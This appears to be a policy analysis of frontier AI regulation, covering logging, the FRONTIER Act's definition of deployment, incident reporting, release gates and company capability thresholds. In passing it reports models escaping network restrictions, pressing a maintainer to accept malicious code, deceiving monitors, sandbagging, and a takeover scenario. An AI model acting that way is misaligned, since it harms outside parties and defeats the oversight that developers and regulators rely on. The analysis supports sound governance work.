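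A company can use logs for some of its monitoring. Every request to an internal model passes through the company's own systems, so it can record what staff asked, which commands the model ran and what permissions it had. It could also send a regulator a hash of each day's log, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If anyone later altered the log, its hash would no longer match the one the regulator holds. The regulator could check for changes without having seen the contents in advance, and would need to read them only during an investigation. The company would have to store the logs where its models can't edit them.

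A matching hash can't prove that the log was complete, but inspectors could compare the log with the hardware's capacity. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the log accounts for 200,000 of them, repairs or idle time may explain some of the other 40,000, and the company should be able to show which ones.

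## Restricting access by outsiders

The main practical argument for restricting a model at the point where outsiders first get to use it is that regulators can notice a release much more easily than what a company does on its own servers. The company announces the model, publishes prices and signs up customers, and an official can check whether it is breaking a ban by trying to buy access.

Drug law already lets companies study a new medicine while keeping it off the market, which is close to what many people want for AI. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but it can give the drug to volunteers under a separate permission. It submits a plan, waits 30 days in case the agency objects, and usually starts with a small group. The comparison is weaker on who bears the risk, because volunteers in a drug trial have agreed to take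 part, while the AI tests of 2026 reached companies and individuals who knew nothing about them.

Releasing a model also opens it to misuse by large numbers of people. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt something catastrophic. If 50 partner organisations each let 20 employees use it, the chance that any of those 1,000 people would do so is about 0.1%, and vetting should lower it further. If 100 million customers could use it, about 100 of them would make an attempt, and the model's filters would have to stop every one.

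### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a detailed attempt to define this point in federal law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, in July. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Under the bill, a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model" doesn't count as deployment.

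The exemption avoids a circular rule. Before or while deploying a new model, a developer would have to publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much it used outside evaluators. If giving an evaluator access counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish the report before the evaluator had found anything.

This report is the main duty that deployment triggers. Nobody has to approve the report, so a company could release a model that its own tests had found dangerous, provided it reported the results honestly and its published safety framework allowed the release. The penalty for a violation would be at most $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. An imprecise exemption does limited damage when deployment brings only a duty to publish. The same wording would matter far more in a law that banned some deployments,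 because a company could try to escape the ban by calling its customers evaluators.

A developer would have to submit another report when it deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding a feature. This definition fits a staged release, in which a company widens access step by step, better than it fits changes to the weights. AISI got much better results from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than from an older one, but replacing the older with the newer wouldn't obviously change how the model is deployed, and the newer checkpoint might not count as a new model either. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for such cases.

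The bill would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so its definitions could replace those in state law. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised its uniform national standards in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft's override applied to laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models.

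The wording may still change. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow.

### Five kinds of access

Applied to five common arrangements, the July definition gives these answers:

| Who has access | Deployment? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who use an unreleased model for their work | No | Employees are not a third party |
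| A contractor who tests it with its safeguards off | No | The primary purpose is evaluation |
| Partner firms that both test it and use it | Probably, but unclear | It depends on which purpose is primary, and whose purpose counts |
| A government institute that tests it with live internet access | No | The primary purpose is evaluation, whatever the model can reach |
| Anyone who downloads its published weights | Yes | The developer has made it available to use, modify and copy |

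Even for staff, the answer is unclear in some cases, because the bill doesn't define "third party". It defines an "affiliate", roughly a company under common control, in order to add up a developer's revenue and spending, but it doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a third party. If affiliates aren't third parties, a developer in a large group could let tens of thousands of people at sister companies use a model without that counting as deployment.

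The contractor's test is exempt however risky the set-up, whether the contractor runs the model ten times in a sealed sandbox or 100,000 times in one that nobody has checked. If the contractor found a real software flaw during the test and sold it, the exemption would be less clear, but evaluation would probably still be the primary purpose of its access.

Partner firms are the hardest case. Anthropic's Mythos Preview partners did cybersecurity work, mostly on their own software. That sounds like use, though it presumably also taught Anthropic something about the model. Suppose a bank's engineers spend 30 hours a week searching the bank's payment code for flaws and 10 hours writing feedback for the developer. Judged by hours, the bank is mainly using the model. But the exemption concerns the purpose of *making the model available*, which suggests that the developer's reasons count. A developer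 that charges nothing and wants the feedback can argue that its primary purpose is evaluation. It also writes the contract, so it can describe the arrangement however it likes.

For a programme like Anthropic's, the answer may not matter much in practice. The bill lets a developer postpone publishing its report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. The developer would still have to give the report to the Commerce Department by the time the partners got access.

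The government institute's test is clearly exempt, but this is the least satisfactory of the five answers because the exemption depends on why the institute has the model, regardless of what the model can reach. The exemption would cover a test like AISI's in July 2026, when a model pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer had more contact with that model than most people will ever have with a product the law treats as deployed.

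Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is clearly deployment, but sending them to a few researchers for evaluation is harder to classify. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment would exempt sharing weights with selected evaluators but include giving a customer ordinary access to a hosted model. The developer can end the customer's access within a minute but can't take back copies of the weights.

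A narrower exemption could cover outside evaluation only while the model stays on servers the developer controls. It could also require a fixed end date and forbid the evaluator from keeping the model's output for its own business. A bank that wants to keep the model's fixes would then clearly be a customer. To avoid excluding some useful research that needs direct access to the weights, the rule would have to let researchers work on the developer's premises or somewhere similarly secure.

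### State and European definitions

California's SB 53 defines deployment in almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act, including the exemption for development and evaluation, so each of the five cases has the same result under both laws.

New York took a broader approach at first. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, as well as making it available to others. It exempted whatever was reasonably necessary for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. Staff who used an unreleased model for ordinary work would therefore have been deploying it. "Reasonably necessary" is also a stricter test than "primary purpose", because a regulator can ask whether an evaluation needed live internet access or 50 partner firms. New York later rewrote the act to follow California's law much more closely.

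Under the EU's AI Act, duties for general-purpose models begin mainly when a company places a model on the EU market, rather than when it "deploys" one. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there commercially, even if it's free. The act excludes research, testing and development before that point, but the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions".

Although that qualification seems to fit AISI's case because it depends on where a test takes place, the act's definition of real-world testing describes a hospital trying out diagnostic software much better than a hacking test. The act defines it as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the act. Nobody intends a general-purpose model to break into companies, and testers run capture-the-flag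 exercises to measure an ability, not to check compliance. It is also debatable whether a test takes place outside a simulated environment if its sandbox has an internet connection that nobody knows about.

Losing the exclusion might not change much for a frontier developer, because the main duties for general-purpose models would still begin only when a model is placed on the market. The act has stricter conditions for real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Testers generally need a plan approved by the authorities, a time limit, and the informed consent of participants. Lawmakers could adapt those conditions to agents with live internet access. A tester can't get consent from everyone an agent might contact, so the practical equivalent would be to let the agent reach only systems whose owners have agreed.

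### Incidents during an exempt test

A test that doesn't count as deployment could still produce an incident that the developer must report. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights or their theft or alteration, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

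Deception must be reported when a model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". Without that exception, a laboratory would have to send a report each time it deliberately got a model to lie to its monitor, which would penalize careful testers and overload the government with paperwork.

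The exception is narrower than it may look. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the developer probably couldn't rely on the exception if the model also hid its tracks from the tester's monitor. It is harder to say whether the deception shows enough added risk to count.

Loss of control has no such exception. SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury, but the FRONTIER Act drops that condition. The Hugging Face break-in looks like loss of control on any ordinary reading. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI are less clear, because the models used internet connections that people had left open or provided, and AISI could stop its runs at any time. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control.

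The deadline also depends on when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found three incidents in late July that dated back as far as April, and a 72-hour deadline would have started running only in July. A developer that seldom reads its transcripts would have less to report than one that searches them thoroughly. The duty to report within the deadline applies only to developers, though an outside evaluator may use the reporting channel, as any member of the public may.

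### Proposed gates

A release gate is a condition a company must meet before outsiders get access. Proposals for gates differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The developer would have to give the department the model's code, training data and weights on request. Testers would use jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) at least as strong as those expected from real attackers, and would give the developer a formal report on the risks.

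The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so a company that had cooperated fully could release a model the day after receiving an alarming report. Its sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, seems to have meant it to collect evidence, since the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The fine for deploying without taking part is at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act's figure is a maximum. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a court would need to go well above the minimum to deter it.

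S. 2938 defines deployment as releasing, selling or providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and has no exemption for evaluation. If "custody" means where the model runs, selling access to a hosted model might not count, which would exclude most commercial AI. A court would more likely read the phrase as covering access by anyone outside the company. Giving an outside contractor access for testing would then count as deployment too. This does little harm under S. 2938, which only requires the developer to join the programme before deployment, but it would be a serious problem in a bill that required a model to pass its tests first.

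The MONITOR Act proposes licences, under which a model stays unreleased until officials approve it. Officials have a reason to be slow, because they will be blamed if they approve a dangerous model, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if they hold a model back. Drug regulators face the same criticism. But a company that needs a licence has a strong reason to supply good evidence quickly, which it wouldn't have if it could release a model unless officials objected.

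A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have given the board 45 days' access to a model. Opponents blocked it in September 2026, the same day a voluntary accord was signed. Forty-five days is far longer than the two or three that Irregular typically gets, but how much it would delay a release depends on when the 45 days begin. If they had begun when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview, they would have ended on April 10, three days after the announcement, but the board would have spent much of that time on early versions that Anthropic was still changing. Starting once the model was finished would have let the board test the final weights, but with a much longer delay. A voluntary accord can begin sooner than a new board, but a company can leave it when a competitor is about to release something.

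In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks among Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published any text or agreed how much power the government should have.

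### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

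The FRONTIER Act uses similar thresholds for harm but lets the commerce secretary act first. After making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90. The company would get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case, but the model would stay offline in the meantime. Anthropic's approach keeps the model available until a judge is persuaded.

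Whether restricting access requires going to court first matters most for published weights. A court can still end access to a hosted model a week after a company starts selling it, though attackers may have done some damage by then. A ruling a week after a company publishes a model's weights is almost useless, because thousands of people may already have copies. A requirement to go to court first is therefore easier to defend for hosted models, and a bill could treat the two cases differently.

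One reason to involve a judge is that an official who can switch off a company's main product could use that power to punish a political opponent or favour a competitor. After the government's suspension order in June, Anthropic unsurprisingly wanted the government's power to be narrower. The company also had an obvious financial interest in limiting it.

Both sets of thresholds are a poor match for ordinary misuse. The FRONTIER Act counts damage of more than $1 billion from "a single incident". If criminals used a newly released model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 small businesses, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft would probably count as a separate incident. The emergency power might therefore not cover misuse by many people, which is one of the best reasons to restrict release.

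Critics also objected to the draft's rules on evaluators, who would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. The developers they examined could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Stanciuc reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry" about the draft. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. This would address only some of the complaints.

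### Releases that companies have held back

Companies have so far set most access restrictions themselves. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, though no law required it to, and decided for itself when safeguards were good enough for the general release of a similar model in June. A staged release like this lets a developer see how a small group uses a model before giving more people access.

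Restricting access also means that the developer chooses who gets protected first. A large software company with early access can use the model to look for flaws in its own products, but a hospital whose software supplier is outside the programme can't have its software checked this way and may not know that the model exists.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

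This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of a test. But a company still has the weights after it shelves a release, and OpenAI could have gone on using GPT-6.1 Astra to write code or help train its successor. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had locked even its own researchers out of a different model, but the reported decision on GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't establish whether it did anything similar. Using a model that is deceptive and strays from its tasks inside the company would be worrying, arguably more so than releasing it, because the model would have access to the company's own systems.

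Disclosure rules tied to deployment make it harder for the public to learn about models that companies don't deploy. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to publish a report on every new model it deploys, but not on one it decides is too dangerous to deploy. As under SB 53, large developers would send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so officials might learn about a shelved model while the public did not. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supports the bill, wants binding rules during development and before deployment, and after a model is in widespread use, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

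### Whether delaying release helps

Some people who worry about powerful AI think that holding back releases can make things worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, makes this case mainly about AI takeover. It describes a company that repeatedly uses a model internally to help build a stronger one, which it then releases or puts to work internally. If a model eventually has the ability and desire to take control, the disaster may happen only after its public release, but its goals will have come largely from the earlier model that did the research. By the time anyone tests the final model before release, it may be so good at appearing safe, or at persuading people to release it, that the test can't stop it.

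On this view, a release gate is in the wrong place, and it also has drawbacks. While the public waits, the company keeps improving its models in private, which widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else knows about. Voters and officials react to the models they can see, so they would prepare for an older generation. The delay would also add to the concentration of power that Apollo Research warned about and leave outside safety researchers studying weaker models.

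A fixed delay also matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every *T* months, and a company releases each model *d* months after it starts using it internally. The newest internal model can then complete tasks 2^(*d*/*T*) times as long as the newest public one. With a four-month delay and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2. If AI research assistants cut the doubling time to two months, the same delay makes the ratio 4. To keep this ratio steady, a regulator would have to shorten the delay just as the models became more alarming.

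The usual reply is that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. Mythos Preview's partners had about nine weeks between its announcement and the general release of a similar model. Suppose they found a serious flaw on the first day, the supplier had a fix at once, and half of the computers still at risk installed it each month. About 23% would still be exposed after nine weeks, and about 5% after another nine. Because the first nine weeks would protect far more computers than the next nine, a short delay could provide much of the benefit. Real fixes take longer to write, which favours a somewhat longer delay, but competitors may release an equally skilled model in the meantime and end the defenders' advantage early.

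The essay partly agrees. It argues that delay is good for preventing misuse in the near term, unclear over the next one to five years, and probably bad after that. It also allows that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models permanently behind, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. But that would be very expensive and take unusual discipline. If a company then abandoned the policy, the public would face a sudden jump in ability instead of a series of smaller ones.

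Giving selected defenders early access seems to narrow the gap for them without arming attackers. The essay questions whether this achieves much, because most of the value of a release comes from wide awareness and from many people discovering what a model can do. That seems right for public understanding but is less convincing for software flaws, because a few dozen companies maintain much of the code that everyone else runs and can act on what they find without public debate.

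In biology, nine weeks' notice would do little good, because nobody can send out a patch that makes people immune to a new virus. The essay suggests that refusals work better there, because a model can decline to help with dangerous biology without hindering most defenders. Developers could then release the model with filters and skip most of the delay, but only if determined users can't get around the filters and the developers don't publish the weights.

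According to the essay, releasing quickly has one serious drawback, plausibly the biggest. Other developers can use a public model to speed up their own research or train on its answers, so each release may shorten the time until much stronger systems arrive. The author guesses that the benefits outweigh this drawback, but that is hard to check. Someone who thinks society mainly needs more time could reasonably conclude the opposite from the same facts.

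The essay recommends against delaying release unless development and internal use slow down as well. Among the proposed gates, the FRONTIER Act's emergency order can cover development and internal use, so an official could pause the whole process. S. 2938 forbids only deployment, so a company waiting to join its testing programme could keep training. The essay's author sees one indirect argument for delaying release alone, that it might make later limits on internal use easier to pass, and would like people who support a delay for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

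## Limits tied to what a model can do

The rules described so far all depend on identifying a stage, such as training, testing, internal use or release. A rule could instead require stated protections for any model that reaches a set level of ability, wherever anyone runs it. Nobody would then have to decide whether an engineer who tries a new checkpoint on her own code is testing the model or using it.

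Suppose a law covered any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The model's developer would have to store the weights where no single employee could copy them, record everything the model does, and be able to stop it within a minute. Those requirements suit a training run, a hacking test, an overnight research job and a customer's session equally well. Other requirements, such as filters on hacking requests, would interfere with testing. Such a law would probably work best if it specified what the protections must achieve and let the controls differ between stages.

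### Three company frameworks

The leading companies have written policies of this kind, usually called frontier safety frameworks. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns misaligned models in positions where they could do lasting damage. The fourth concerns automated research and development, and either of two conditions triggers it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and that help is plausibly a large part of the reason.

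Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it sounds, because progress compounds. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year brings two years of progress, which is an 81-fold gain.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, misbehaviour and unauthorised training. It also plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments and outside review of its risk reports. The policy recommends more for the industry, including security against the most capable governments and controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet those recommendations on its own.

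OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the basis for managing the company's most serious risks. Each category has a High level, for models that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical level, for models that create new ones. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it hadn't worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, and it committed to halting development of any such model until it had.

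The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one such level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. For such a model, the framework recommends security strong enough to resist most operations by leading state hackers. Google would also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before releasing the model or using it internally on a large scale.

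| | Anthropic: automated research | OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Google DeepMind: automated research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Logs and security plans apply, with no general duty to stop | Safeguards required, or development halts | Weight security |
| Testing | Same logs and security plans | Safeguards required | Weight security |
| Internal use | Risk report on models that add significant new risk | Safeguards required | Safety case before large-scale use |
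| Release | Risk report | Safeguards required | Safety case before launch |

The frameworks agree most about protecting the weights, which makes sense because theft is a risk whether or not a model has been deployed. They differ most about training, where only OpenAI's clearly calls for a halt. The strength of that commitment depends on what safeguards OpenAI would accept as adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

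### Finding the threshold by crossing it

A company usually learns that a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, and by then testers have already been running a model with the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and several days of internal tests. The safeguards that its framework requires during the development of a Critical model could therefore cover only the rest of Astra's development.

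A "cannot rule out" trigger is at least cautious, because a company can act on doubt without waiting for proof, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing.

The standard remedy is to leave a safety margin by starting protections at an alert level below the real limit. The size of this margin depends on how much a model could improve before the next test. If an ability doubles every *T* months and tests come every *t* months, it can grow between tests by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). If it doubles every three months and tests come every two months, the factor is 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

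Suppose the limit is the ability to complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. Dividing 40 by 1.6 gives an alert level of about 25 hours. A model that can complete 24-hour tasks today would not trigger the alert. Two months later, its successor might complete 38-hour tasks, triggering the alert when it is already close to the limit.

That assumes the protections are ready on the day of the test. If they take another month to install, the ability can grow for three months, so the alert level has to drop to 20 hours. The table shows how quickly the margin widens.

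| Time from one test until protections from the next are working | Alert level if ability doubles every 3 months | Alert level if it doubles every 6 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 25 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 months | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 16 hours | 6 hours |
| 6 months | 10 hours | 2½ hours |

Imperfect elicitation widens it further. If testers bring out only 70% of what a model can do, the first figure in the table falls from 25 hours to about 18.

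A wide margin places little burden on a company when the protection is logging or stricter control of the weights, but a heavy one when the protection is keeping a product off the market, because the company would be holding back models that are far below the limit.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a margin of this kind. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) to become dangerous. In October 2024, according to its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. The new policy dropped the fixed factor because Anthropic's methods couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because rushed testers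 had done a worse job of elicitation. The longer interval is reasonable when progress is slow, but if ability doubles every three months, it could grow fourfold between tests instead of twofold.

Google DeepMind's framework also uses early-warning tests, with an alert threshold meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. All such margins assume that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, because no one can calculate a margin for a jump of unknown size. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its safety argument.

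### A threshold met in advance

A company can also act on a forecast, which in principle lets it put protections in place before the dangerous model exists. Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows this because it covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

In November 2026 Anthropic used that option. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its planned sale of shares. In an earlier filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it reported that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.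 Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The announcement changed little under the policy. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop training a model or to stop its staff from using one. The policy commits the company to delay development and release in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has close competitors and some of them can't make that argument.

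The firmest new duty is outside review. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must examine the full text and comment publicly. But Anthropic's determination was about expected models, so the company could plausibly argue that no model has crossed the threshold and the duty hasn't begun. Anthropic had already started some of the other work planned for this level, including the ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April.

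Anthropic made a bigger change on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks fit, so the company didn't need the threshold to justify this. Pausing general release doesn't by itself stop training or internal use, where AI speeds up AI research.

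### A shared limit on text prediction

Each of these companies chooses its own thresholds and tests, but OpenAI's leaders have proposed that the labs agree on common ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. A lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

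The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The model reads a passage it has never seen and gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers note the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

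loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has measured loss since GPT-3.5 on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. A limit based on loss would need to be precise to about two decimal places, because a drop of only about 0.23 separates a 2022 chatbot from a system that does original mathematics.

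Loss has advantages for anyone trying to separate study from use. A lab measures it just by having the model read text. The model runs no commands, so the measurement needs no sandbox and can't reach anyone else's server. Engineers can track loss throughout pretraining and stop close to a limit, without the wide margins that testing every few months requires. They can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for that reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several.

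It is less clear how labs could use loss to measure how far a model exceeds people. Language models overtook humans at predicting the next token years ago, when they were much worse than humans at most other things. To work out what a given loss means, labs would still have to run capability tests on models with that loss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

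Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models illustrate the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The difference came from training after pretraining, which the loss doesn't measure. As with a compute threshold that counts only pretraining, a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use its remaining chips for reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Mythos Preview got around its network restrictions during reinforcement learning, so moving effort to that stage could well increase the risk.

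A lab that wanted to look less advanced could easily game the measure. It could divide its test code into longer tokens, which are harder to predict, and its loss per token would rise without any change in the model's ability. It could also choose messier code. Each lab currently uses its own private code, so scores of 0.76 from OpenAI and Anthropic may not be comparable. An outside body could test every lab's models on the same secret text and measure the loss per character, which would fix most of these problems until the text leaked.

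The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays don't name anyone who would check the labs' figures, whereas Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators embedded in the labs. In a short comment on the Altman and Brockman essay, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and education, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if a limit moves whenever a lab is satisfied with its own safeguards, but it would be less fair if someone else had to be satisfied.

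Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists these limits among five principles for a law, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing the frontier. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. The draft SAFE AI Act, which would bound the growth of capabilities, comes closest of any bill to setting such a speed limit.

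### Faulty measurements and changing rules

A limit tied to what a model can do covers cases that a release rule misses. It would apply to a model that a company decides not to release but keeps using, to the stronger model that Anthropic keeps for its own staff, and to a government test with live internet access. It wouldn't have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because filling in a web form requires no dangerous ability. Some harm comes from giving an ordinary model the wrong permissions, and the remedy is to restrict them.

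Within its proper range, the approach depends on accurate measurement. A model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it could. A model that deliberately failed every hacking task longer than 15 hours would stay below the first three alert levels in the left-hand column of the table above, whatever its real ability. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss. To counter sandbagging, testers can train a copy of the model specifically to succeed at the task, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is holding back, but neither method is certain to work.

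Measuring real work is another check. Anthropic's trigger for accelerated progress depends on the company's overall research results, which would be hard for a single model to fake. But this evidence arrives late and is difficult to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that an earlier version of this threshold had been reached, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". A developer with a product to sell will be tempted to resolve such doubts in its own favour, although Anthropic did not do so in November.

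Companies can also rewrite the rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that promise with company plans and separate recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have foreseen the problem in 2023, and an unconditional promise to pause offers little assurance if the company withdraws it when it may soon have to pause.

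OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes a clause that lets the company change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the competitor. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding harmful manipulation to its own list.

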